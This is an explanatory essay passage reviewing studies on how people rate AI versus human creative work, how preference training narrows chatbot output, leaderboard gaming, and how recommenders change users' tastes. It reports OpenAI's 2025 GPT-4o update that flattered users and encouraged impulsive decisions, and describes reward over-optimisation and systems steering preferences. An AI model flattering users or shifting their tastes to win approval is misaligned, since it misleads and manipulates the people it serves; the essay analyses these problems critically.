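But this correlation can't show whether people enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or infer that a person made it because they find it moving. Something that one viewer sees in a picture and others don't, such as a sense of purpose, could also cause both responses. The equation can't rule this out because it controls only for what is constant for a person or a picture. Some people may also have picked a favourite that was consistent with their earlier answers.

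Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one, rather than after. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to answer "human", even though they rated the AI poems higher on average. It's still unclear whether the ratings influenced the guesses or the reverse, since a reader can form a suspicion in the first line and rate the poem accordingly.

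In the same experiment, other participants were randomly told either that every poem was by a named poet or that every poem was by AI. Those told it was a poet rated the poems 0.81 points higher, though the poets' fame may have contributed. When people guessed the author, they rated poems they thought were human 0.89 points higher than those they thought were AI. So beliefs about the author can change ratings by about that much, but they may not have caused the gap when people were guessing.

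People who disliked AI art in general often still liked particular examples. Among the participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite, and 80% of those people thought a human had made it. But the participants were all readers of one blog, and the organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious defects.

### What a label changes

Researchers can test whether people's beliefs about who wrote a text affect how they judge it by giving everyone the same text and varying what they are told about its author. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 such experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, using only texts written by ChatGPT. Telling people that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing,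 Berg Research Finds*. The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, when ChatGPT was still fairly new, so attitudes may have changed since.

The researchers tried many ways to reduce the penalty. Their *Online Appendix* describes stories about animals and aliens, an AI author with a name, a gender and a picture, and a human author who used AI as a tool. Alien characters helped in one experiment, but nothing helped reliably. Readers liked a text by a person using AI no better than one by an AI tool. People who saw the AI label also thought the text was less authentic and had taken less effort. These beliefs statistically explained much of the penalty, but some people may have called a story inauthentic because they hadn't enjoyed it.

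*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a smaller and more recent experiment, found no reliable penalty for crediting a story to AI. It analysed responses from 254 Americans who had each read one of two short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The stories were credited to "J. Taylor", to Claude or to nobody. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with Taylor's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. The rating with Claude's name was about 4% lower than with Taylor's, so there could be a small penalty that the experiment couldn't detect. But simple prejudice against AI wouldn't explain why the stories did worst with no author named.

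The labels changed how long people thought the story had taken to write: typically 148 minutes for Taylor, 75 for the unnamed author and 6 for Claude. Under each label, people who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more. Yet average enjoyment was nearly the same under the Taylor and Claude labels. Perceived effort may therefore affect enjoyment less than the correlation suggests, and readers may assume that a story they enjoyed took longer to write.

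People also differed in a way the average didn't show. Those with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story when they thought a human had written it, while those with a high opinion showed no such preference.

Alwin de Rooij combined the results of many experiments in *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*. Knowing that AI was involved had small negative effects on what people perceived, how they felt about the work and how they valued it, and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they found in it. De Rooij told PsyPost, in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, that the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies and should now be tested in galleries and museums.

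The setting can also matter. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which attributing human-written Airbnb profiles to AI reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that Amazon has a mixture of human and AI books, so readers there may suspect any book, even without a label.

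### Jokes and memes

Toplyn and Amir (2025), in *Can AI Make Us Laugh?*, compared jokes from an AI system called Witscript with jokes by a professional comedy writer and found that audiences laughed about the same amount at both. Laughter measures an audience's response directly, and it leaves less time than a rating form for second thoughts about the author. The comparison is narrow, though, because it includes only one human writer.

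Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* describes a blind test in which 98 people rated memes made by GPT-4o, by people, and by people using AI. GPT-4o's memes had the highest average ratings for humour, creativity and shareability, but among the best memes, the human ones were funnier. So people who share only the funniest memes they see might share more human ones.

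Experiments have had mixed results on whether an AI label makes a joke less funny. Joshi (2025), in *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor*, asked people to rate jokes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those who didn't know the source rated them 3.34 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.93 among those who did. Each group had only about 30 people, and the significance test appears to treat each person's 25 ratings as ratings from 25 different people.

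Joshi also reports that people identified the source correctly 43% of the time. But the group that did this task saw only AI jokes, so the figure means they mistook 57% of them for human ones, and it doesn't show whether they could tell AI jokes from human jokes.

*A funny companion* (2025) found no evidence that people find jokes less funny when they believe AI wrote them. People rated jokes 1.94 points funnier than non-humorous texts when they believed AI had written both, and 1.63 points funnier when they believed a person had. The difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant.

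Some jokes only work if the audience knows who is telling them. A complaint about having no body, for example, is a different joke when a person tells it. In *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an AI comedian that joked about being a machine, and 32 people found it funnier than an ordinary GPT chatbot. The researchers had also used interviews with comedians to design it, so the machine persona may not be the only reason it did better.

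### What blind testing leaves out

Hume's demand that critics be free from prejudice seems to support blind testing. If people rate the same poem lower after hearing that AI wrote it, the words can't explain the difference. In PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Raj says the label experiments don't measure the quality of AI writing, because the text never changed.

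The argument for blind tests assumes that people are judging only the work itself. Warhol's Brillo boxes would tie with the supermarket cartons in a blind test, although the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that only Warhol's boxes are art. Similarly, if a best man gives a touching speech about the groom and the guests later learn that a chatbot wrote it, they were right about the sentences but wrong to take the speech as evidence of what he had noticed about his friend over the years and the effort he had put into saying it well. If people are also judging authorship, intention and effort, a blind test withholds relevant facts.

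Looking at which judgements change when a picture is labelled "made by AI" can help distinguish prejudice from a response to relevant information. Viewers are mistaken if the label makes the colours seem duller, since the colours haven't changed, but they may be right to doubt that a lonely figure expresses somebody's grief. De Rooij's finding that labels affect meaning more than perception suggests that much of the effect could be reasonable doubt of this sort. But viewers can be prejudiced about meaning too, because the label doesn't show how much a person contributed. Someone who spent weeks directing an image generator may have intended a great deal.

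Label experiments can't show which of two ratings is right, because they measure only the gap between them. Calling that gap a "penalty" implies that the rating with the human label is correct, but in most of these experiments the human label is false. Todasco and Cesare's readers credited J. Taylor, the supposed author, with about two and a half hours of work that nobody had done. If effort should count, the rating with the human label is too high, and the rating with the AI label is more accurate.

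People still think about the maker when the label is hidden. Readers who saw no author's name imagined an author anyway, and typically guessed that this person had spent 75 minutes on the story. Most participants in the picture test believed that a human had made their favourite. Some of the approval that AI work receives in blind tests may therefore be approval of an imagined person, and it might not last once people learn that AI made the work.

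Researchers could test whether knowing the source changes people's preference between human and AI works by showing them both, each with a true label, a false label or no label. Most label experiments use works from only one source, and the two writing studies used no labels. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether readers would still prefer the AI passages if they knew who wrote them. They add that readers might buy AI books anyway if they were much cheaper. The 6.2% penalty can't settle this either, because it is a change in ratings of single texts, while the writing studies recorded choices between two. A blind test can show that a model writes prose readers enjoy, but a publisher who wants to know whether readers would accept the model in place of a novelist has to test readers who know that a model wrote the text.

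## What training on predicted approval does to AI output

The habits typical of AI prose may come partly from how developers train chatbots to please people. Many of these habits disappeared after fine-tuning on an author's books. Training chatbots to please people can make people like each answer more, but it can also make the answers more alike.

A developer starts with a base model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The developer usually trains it next on example answers, then on raters' preferences, using a reward model's scores.

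Each step of preference training loses information about what people like. Raters judge each answer on its own, often after one reading, so they don't mark a model down for telling everyone the same joke. The reward model then gives each text a single score, which can't represent differences in taste within an audience.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the average ratings less well when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because when answers hardly differ in quality, chance accounts for more of the difference between their average ratings. But the reward model still scores one answer above another, and training on those scores can greatly magnify a small difference.

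If developers only maximised the score, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each answer y the probability

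π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the original model, r(y) is its reward, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the original model tells two jokes equally often and 55% of people prefer the first. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, the trained model tells the first joke e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times as often as the second. The first joke's share rises from 50% to 88%, even though the reward model predicts the votes perfectly and only 55% of people prefer that joke.

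Real reward models also make mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that too much training against a reward model can keep raising its scores while making the outputs worse by the standard those scores were meant to approximate.

### Why familiar answers win

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference data contain a typicality bias, meaning that raters favour familiar, predictable text. Psychologists have long found that people prefer things they have encountered repeatedly and things that are easy to process. A perfect reward model would learn this preference too.

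The original model's probability for a text is a convenient measure of how typical it is, so Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Here u(y) is how good the answer is apart from its familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a request and cancels out.) Substituting this into the solution above turns exp(r(y)/β) into exp(u(y)/β) × π₀(y)^(α/β), so

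π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for all equally good jokes, so their relative probabilities depend only on their original probabilities raised to the power γ. This power is above one whenever raters favour familiar text at all.

Suppose γ = 3 and the original model tells two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time. Cubing gives 0.216 and 0.064, so the trained model tells the first joke 77% of the time (0.216/0.280) and the second 23%. The effect is stronger with more jokes to choose from. If the original model tells one joke 20% of the time and eight others 10% each, the trained model tells the first joke 50% of the time.

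To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more typical one got a higher rating for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. In four more datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time, though GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of these.

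An exponent of 3 is only an illustration, and the measured bias could imply a much smaller one. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a joke of 50 tokens, an estimated α of 0.57 becomes about 0.011 in the formula. With β at 0.1, the exponent γ would be only 1.1, and a 60/40 split would become 61/39. With β at 0.01, the same split would become 70/30.

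Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more typical and more helpful. Calling a preference for familiar answers a "bias" assumes that familiarity isn't part of what makes an answer good. That assumption is plausible for jokes, but nobody has a measure of a joke's quality, u(y), that leaves familiarity out.

Preference training isn't the only cause of lost variety. Zhang and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, a family of open models, by having them continue poems. They scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity between the continuations. Variety was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers, and 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss came before preference training began, although some of the base model's variety may have been incoherence.

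### How alike are the answers?

Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar answers were, both from the same model and from different models. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer every request 50 times. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated texts score close to 0.

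For 79% of the pairs of model and request, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which makes the match less surprising, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also shared whole phrases in their advertisements for an iPhone case.

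It is hard to say whether a similarity score of 0.8 is high. Answers to different requests score about 0.1, but they don't share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. Answering the same request therefore accounts for much of the similarity, but not all of it.

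The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and the other about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. In a set of the original answers, 90% had a river and only 3% had weaving. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, mainly because there was one very large group and many small ones.

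People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how many would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers they got from online workers.

These experiments have no human baseline, so they can't show that models are less varied than the people they might replace. They also don't show why the models are similar. Developers may have used similar preference data, but they may also have trained their models on the same text or on one another's outputs. Someone who asks three chatbots for ideas may therefore get less variety than they expect.

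### Enjoyable kitsch

Even a varied set of stories could share a weakness that readers' approval doesn't reveal. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that AI-written art is generally kitsch, using three criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch depicts a subject that reliably triggers stock emotions, such as love or nostalgia. It makes the subject instantly recognisable with competent but conventional techniques. And it adds little to what people already associate with the subject. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet reminds its owner of a happy week in Paris without showing them anything new about the tower.

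They say that learning to predict the next word makes a model's style conventional, and that training on people's approval gives its output mass appeal. They add that the model has no artistic intention of its own.

To test whether readers find AI fiction kitschier than human fiction, researchers took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a fiction competition. The 2024 model GPT-4o summarised the premise of each and wrote a new story from the summary. Readers chose the kitschier story in each pair without being told who wrote them. In a pilot study, the AI story got 50.7% of the votes, but people had very different ideas of what "kitsch" meant, so the 101 readers in the main study first chose one of four definitions.

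| What readers took "kitsch" to mean | Judged the AI story kitschier |
|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 31.8% |
| Quirky or niche taste | 42.2% |

The first two definitions correspond to Kulka's first two criteria. Overall, readers judged the AI story kitschier 59.5% of the time and enjoyed it more 67% of the time.

The method may have made the AI stories more sentimental. One human story shows a man drinking on a park bench and leaves readers to work out what he has done. GPT-4o's summary of the premise begins with "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair", and the new story had to be based on that summary. The experiment also didn't include a model without preference training, so it can't show that such training produces kitsch. Readers didn't judge whether the stories added anything to their understanding of the subject, which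 is Kulka's third criterion.

The result still matters for training, because raters who compare stories are often asked a question like "Which did you enjoy more?" A reward model trained on these readers' answers would favour the AI stories and whatever made them kitschy. Readers who defined kitsch as easy reading enjoyed the AI story more 80% of the time when they thought it was the kitschier one, and 52% of the time when they thought the human story was kitschier.

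### Competing for votes

Developers also compete for approval directly. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models in the ranking.

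The highest score among several versions of a model tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. If ten identical models each receive a score with a typical error of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it chooses the best of several scores. Arena estimated the advantage at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows private tests of multiple versions, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until the released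 model has received enough new votes.

Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but a model tailored to Arena's voters keeps its advantage. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from the site, the version trained with no Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the version trained with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that an AI judge, not people, had decided the ArenaHard contests. The experiment shows that a model can improve a great deal on one measure of approval without becoming more knowledgeable, but it doesn't show how many human votes the model would gain.

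### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

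The tests before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The results looked good, but people enjoy flattery, so a flattering model can do well on such measures. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

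The testers had noticed something they couldn't fully put into words and the ratings didn't reflect. That is a reason to investigate when experts' hunches and users' votes disagree, though it doesn't mean the hunches are generally better. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when the ratings are good.

### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a way to reduce this sameness without further training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. They reason that the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list.

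In creative writing, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by an automatic measure. People also compared pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Their ratings averaged 1.83 when the model wrote one joke at a time and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. But asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so the probabilities added little. They helped more with poems, which averaged 1.90 when written one at a time, 2.07 when the model was asked for five, and 2.39 with verbalized sampling.

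*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers, it covered 93% of the possibilities when asked plainly for all of them and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

Other prompts can help too. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't reliably increase, and more answers were hard to classify. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* has the model write a random string of characters and use it to choose an answer. This produced more varied output than other methods on the NoveltyBench benchmark.

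Developers can also change the training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models produce more varied output than the texts they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety. Developers can also reward a group of answers for differing from one another, which adds information that is missing when each answer is rated separately. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called DARLING that multiplies a measure of quality by a measure of variety. If both run from 0 to 1, a polished but familiar joke might score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a slightly weaker but more unusual one 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Nonsense with a quality of zero would score zero, however unusual it was.

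*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (October 2026) combines further training on creative writing with rewards for variety in genre, style, tone and the names of people and places. It reports large gains in variety without a loss of quality. But these rewards are also targets, and a model could meet them by writing a western, a romance and a ghost story with the same plot.

Even if a model can produce varied work, people may not see it. If an app generates five different jokes about coffee and shows each user the one with the highest predicted approval, everyone may get the same familiar joke.

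## How recommendations change the tastes they predict

An app that keeps showing people the same familiar jokes may also change what they find funny, but this won't be obvious from its records. Suppose a user of a comedy app likes ten puns a month, and a year later likes twenty. The app may have changed what the user sees, by showing twice as many puns, of which the user likes the same proportion as before. It may have changed what the user chooses, by labelling puns "95% match" so that the user tries more of them. Or it may have changed what the user wants, because after a year of seeing puns the user enjoys them more.

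The records show twenty likes whatever the cause, but only a change in the user's tastes brought about by the system is an induced preference shift. The difference might appear if the app stopped recommending puns. A user with unchanged tastes should go back to about ten likes a month, while one who had learned to enjoy puns might go looking for them.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts an early debate about such predictions. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was hopeless because people would react to any authoritative forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecaster can account for the reaction. If the outcome changes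 without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will still be right after people react to it.

Suppose an app tells listeners what share of people will like a new song, and the forecast influences them as follows:

share who like the song = 0.2 + 0.5 × predicted share

With no forecast, 20% of listeners would like the song. (The formula treats a forecast of 0% like no forecast, although forecasting 0% might put people off.) If the app predicts 40%, the share who like the song is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The forecast is correct, but half of the people who like the song do so because of the forecast.

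The app can arrive at this forecast without anyone knowing the formula. Suppose it starts by predicting 20%, the true share among people who saw no forecast. Then 30% like the song, so the developers retrain the app to predict 30%. Now 35% like it, then 37.5%, and each round halves the remaining distance to 40%. A first forecast of 80% would also move towards 40%, through 60%, 50% and 45%. The forecast of 40% is a stable point because it brings about the behaviour that confirms it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. To the developers, this could look like a change in public taste that the app was learning to track.

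Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, worked out when retraining settles down like this. In their framework, a model with settings θ produces data D(θ), because people respond to its predictions. Retraining then chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the settings with the lowest average error on D(θₜ)

They prove that retraining converges on a single stable point if

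ε < γ/β

ε measures how much the data change when the settings change. γ is a minimum for how sharply the error formula curves upwards around the best settings, and β is a maximum for how fast its slope changes with the settings or the data. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the song example ε is 0.5, so this limit is also 0.5, which matches the sequence above.

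If the influence is too strong, retraining can push forecasts to an extreme. Suppose the share of people who like a song is 1.5 times the forecast minus 0.2, with limits at 0 and 1. A forecast of 40% is still correct, but after a forecast of 42%, 43% of people like the song. Retraining on that result raises the share to 44.5%, and eventually everyone likes the song. A forecast of 38% leads to a share of 37%, and eventually nobody likes it. Two equally good songs could end up at opposite extremes because their first forecasts differed slightly, much as early luck separated songs in the Music Lab. Forecasts can also swing back and forth for ever if people avoid songs that the app presents as popular.

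### Stable, accurate and still misleading

An unstable forecast can have smaller errors than a stable one. Suppose the developers score the app by counting each listener's response as 1 for a like and 0 for anything else, then squaring the difference from the forecast. At the stable forecast of 40%, the average error is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If the app predicts 0% instead, only 20% like the song and the average error is 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0² = 0.20. The 0% forecast is false, but it scores better because it discourages people from liking the song, and responses are easier to predict when more of them are the same.

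Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error on the data it produces. "Optimal" here refers only to accuracy, not to whether listeners are better off. They prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the models' influence on the data is weak enough and the error formula meets further conditions.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the same framework to separate two ways a forecaster can reduce errors, which are learning what people currently do and steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. On the data collected under the existing 40% forecast, a forecast of 0% would have an average error of 0.40, far worse than the existing one. Its error falls to 0.20 only after listeners react to it, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

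High accuracy therefore can't show that a system has left tastes unchanged. A second song might appeal to 40% of people whatever the app predicted. The app would predict 40% for both songs and be right about both, and collecting more data at the same forecasts wouldn't distinguish them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the forecaster hears nothing there that challenges the forecast. If the developers showed some listeners a forecast of 20%, the second song would still appeal to 40% of them, but the first would appeal to only 30%. A hold-out group that saw no forecast would also reveal the difference.

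Even that experiment wouldn't show what had changed in the people who liked the song because of the forecast. Some may have pressed "like" to go along with everyone else, and some may have listened more patiently and enjoyed it. In the framework, the same model also always produces the same data, regardless of what came before, so removing the forecast in the song example would return the share to 20% at once. A listener who has learned to love jazz still loves it after closing the app, so induced preference shifts need a different kind of model.

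### Models in which tastes move

Researchers have built several models in which recommendations affect users' later tastes. The users are hypothetical, so the models show what would follow if people's tastes changed in a particular way, but not whether they actually change that way.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's taste p and an item q as arrows of length one. The person's liking for the item, written p·q, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation, the new taste points in the direction of

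p + η(p·q)q

where η sets how easily the person changes. People move towards things they like and away from things they dislike. Take a listener whose taste is 0.6 jazz and 0.8 folk, and an app that recommends only pure jazz. With η at 0.5, the listener's liking for jazz goes from 0.60 to 0.75, 0.86 and 0.93 in three recommendations. If the listener had started with a slight dislike of jazz, the same recommendations would have produced a strong one.

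In this model, an app can easily get high ratings just by finding something a person likes slightly and recommending it for ever, because the person's taste will come to match it. Ratings near the maximum would therefore be no evidence that the app had found the right music. If there are fewer items than people, everyone whose taste starts near a particular item ends up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

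Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose a different goal: to recommend things people like while leaving their tastes roughly where they started. Always choosing the closest match fails, because even the closest item pulls a person's taste towards itself. A random mixture of items can work if their pulls cancel out on average. This requires a suitable range of items, some way of working out the person's original taste, and people who become less impressionable over time. The model leaves out boredom, although they cite evidence that people tire of very similar recommendations.

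Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, reach a more alarming result. Several of them worked at Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta. Their recommender gives each item a score s and converts it into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, with a score of zero meaning 50%. They assume that

actual chance = predicted chance + γ × α × r(s)

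where r(s) is about 2.33 × s × e^(−s²), γ is how suggestible the user is, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, an item with a predicted chance of 62% has an actual chance of 79%. Below 50%, the actual chance is lower than the prediction. So the recommender keeps adjusting, and the user keeps moving ahead of it.

Under a mild condition on the range of items, Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the only fixed point is complete indifference, where every item has a 50% chance of being liked, and that the system moves away from it. In simulations, users became almost certain to like some items and dislike the rest. Some simulations started from real ratings of films and songs, but the researchers assumed the rule for how users changed. That rule makes every prediction above 50% too low and every prediction below 50% too high, so the shift to extreme tastes follows quite directly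 from the assumption.

The same article reports a live test on Facebook. The company identified people who had seen many videos with borderline nudity, averaging more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For about 37,000 of these people, it cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, and it left the recommendations of a similar group unchanged. Over three weeks the first group saw progressively fewer of these videos, yet its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The test measured only what people saw and did, so it can't show whether their tastes had changed before or during it.

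### Penalising changes in taste

Training a recommender to maximise long-term engagement can reward it for changing people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. If an app has thousands of puns and only a few satirical sketches, a user who comes to love puns will be easier to keep engaged.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking how a new recommender would change users' tastes before releasing it. They train a model on records of what earlier users saw and picked to infer how each user's tastes changed, then simulate how those tastes would change under the new recommender. To infer tastes from choices, they have to assume a rule connecting the two.

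Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes. They set up a trusted range around two reference points, which are the tastes a user started with and the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. During training, the recommender earns

match with current tastes + match with original tastes + match with tastes under random recommendations

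A recommender that turned a satire fan into a pun fan would score well on the first term and badly on the other two.

They tested the idea on simulated users and compared recommenders trained for short-term engagement, for long-term engagement, and for long-term engagement with the penalty.

| Training | Match with current tastes | Match with original tastes | Match with tastes under random recommendations |
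|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

After long-term training without the penalty, the recommender gave users things that suited their new tastes very well but didn't suit their original tastes at all. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, more than the "slight" loss the article describes. The penalised recommender predictably did better in the last two columns, since the researchers trained it to.

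In a more useful test, the researchers had to infer users' tastes, as they would with real people. They trained both long-term recommenders on simulated choices from the inferred model and added up each one's three scores. The recommender with the penalty totalled 15.2 using inferred tastes and 15.5 using the users' true tastes. The one without it totalled 7.2 using inferred tastes but only 3.4 using true ones. The inferred tastes ranked the two recommenders correctly but made the unpenalised one look safer than it was.

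The researchers knew the users' true tastes only because they had invented the users. These users drifted towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy, and the researchers designed the simulation to reward shifting tastes. Real people's tastes may change for many other reasons. The penalty could also discourage welcome changes, such as when a recommender teaches someone to love opera and random recommendations would not have.

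### Displayed ratings change people's own

Experiments give good evidence that showing people a prediction of their rating affects the rating they give. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review this work, much of it their own, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. In experiments they published in 2013, people saw what they believed was a system's prediction of how much they would like something, tried it, and then rated it. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the predictions. On a five-star scale, each star added to the prediction raised people's ratings by about 0.35 of a star.

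Displayed ratings have influenced how people rate films, television programmes, songs and jokes. Cosley and colleagues found this effect in 2003 with films people had seen in the past, and later experiments found it with programmes people had just watched. People may use a displayed rating to fill in a vague memory, but the later results show that poor memory can't be the whole explanation.

To test whether people just copy the rating they see without meaning much by it, Adomavicius and colleagues asked people to name a price for songs they could actually buy. Each extra star in the rating shown raised the amount people were willing to pay by almost 20%, even though they had to listen to a sample first. The ratings were in stars and the prices in cents, so people weren't simply repeating the number they had seen.

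For jokes, showing an average rating from other people affected people's own ratings about as much as showing a personal prediction, and showing both together had no more effect than showing one. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying predicted ratings. Graphics distorted people's ratings less than numbers did, but no design removed the effect. A list of top recommendations without any ratings had no discernible effect on what people thought of the items afterwards, so an app could probably avoid most of this distortion by recommending things without showing predicted ratings.

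Displaying predicted ratings also makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a person would give a joke three stars unaided, but the app displays a prediction of four and the person then gives it 3.35. The app appears to be wrong by 0.65 of a star, when it was wrong by a whole star.

Retraining may correct the mistake, however. If the app now displays 3.35 to similar people, they give the joke 3.12, and in the next round 3.04. The error shrinks here, whereas the song's forecast settled at twice the unaided figure. The results differ because the joke calculation assumes that a displayed rating pulls people towards it from either side, so a correct one has no effect, while the song's forecast only adds listeners. Both patterns are consistent with the finding that higher displayed ratings lead to higher ratings, so that finding alone doesn't show that a feedback loop will go wrong.

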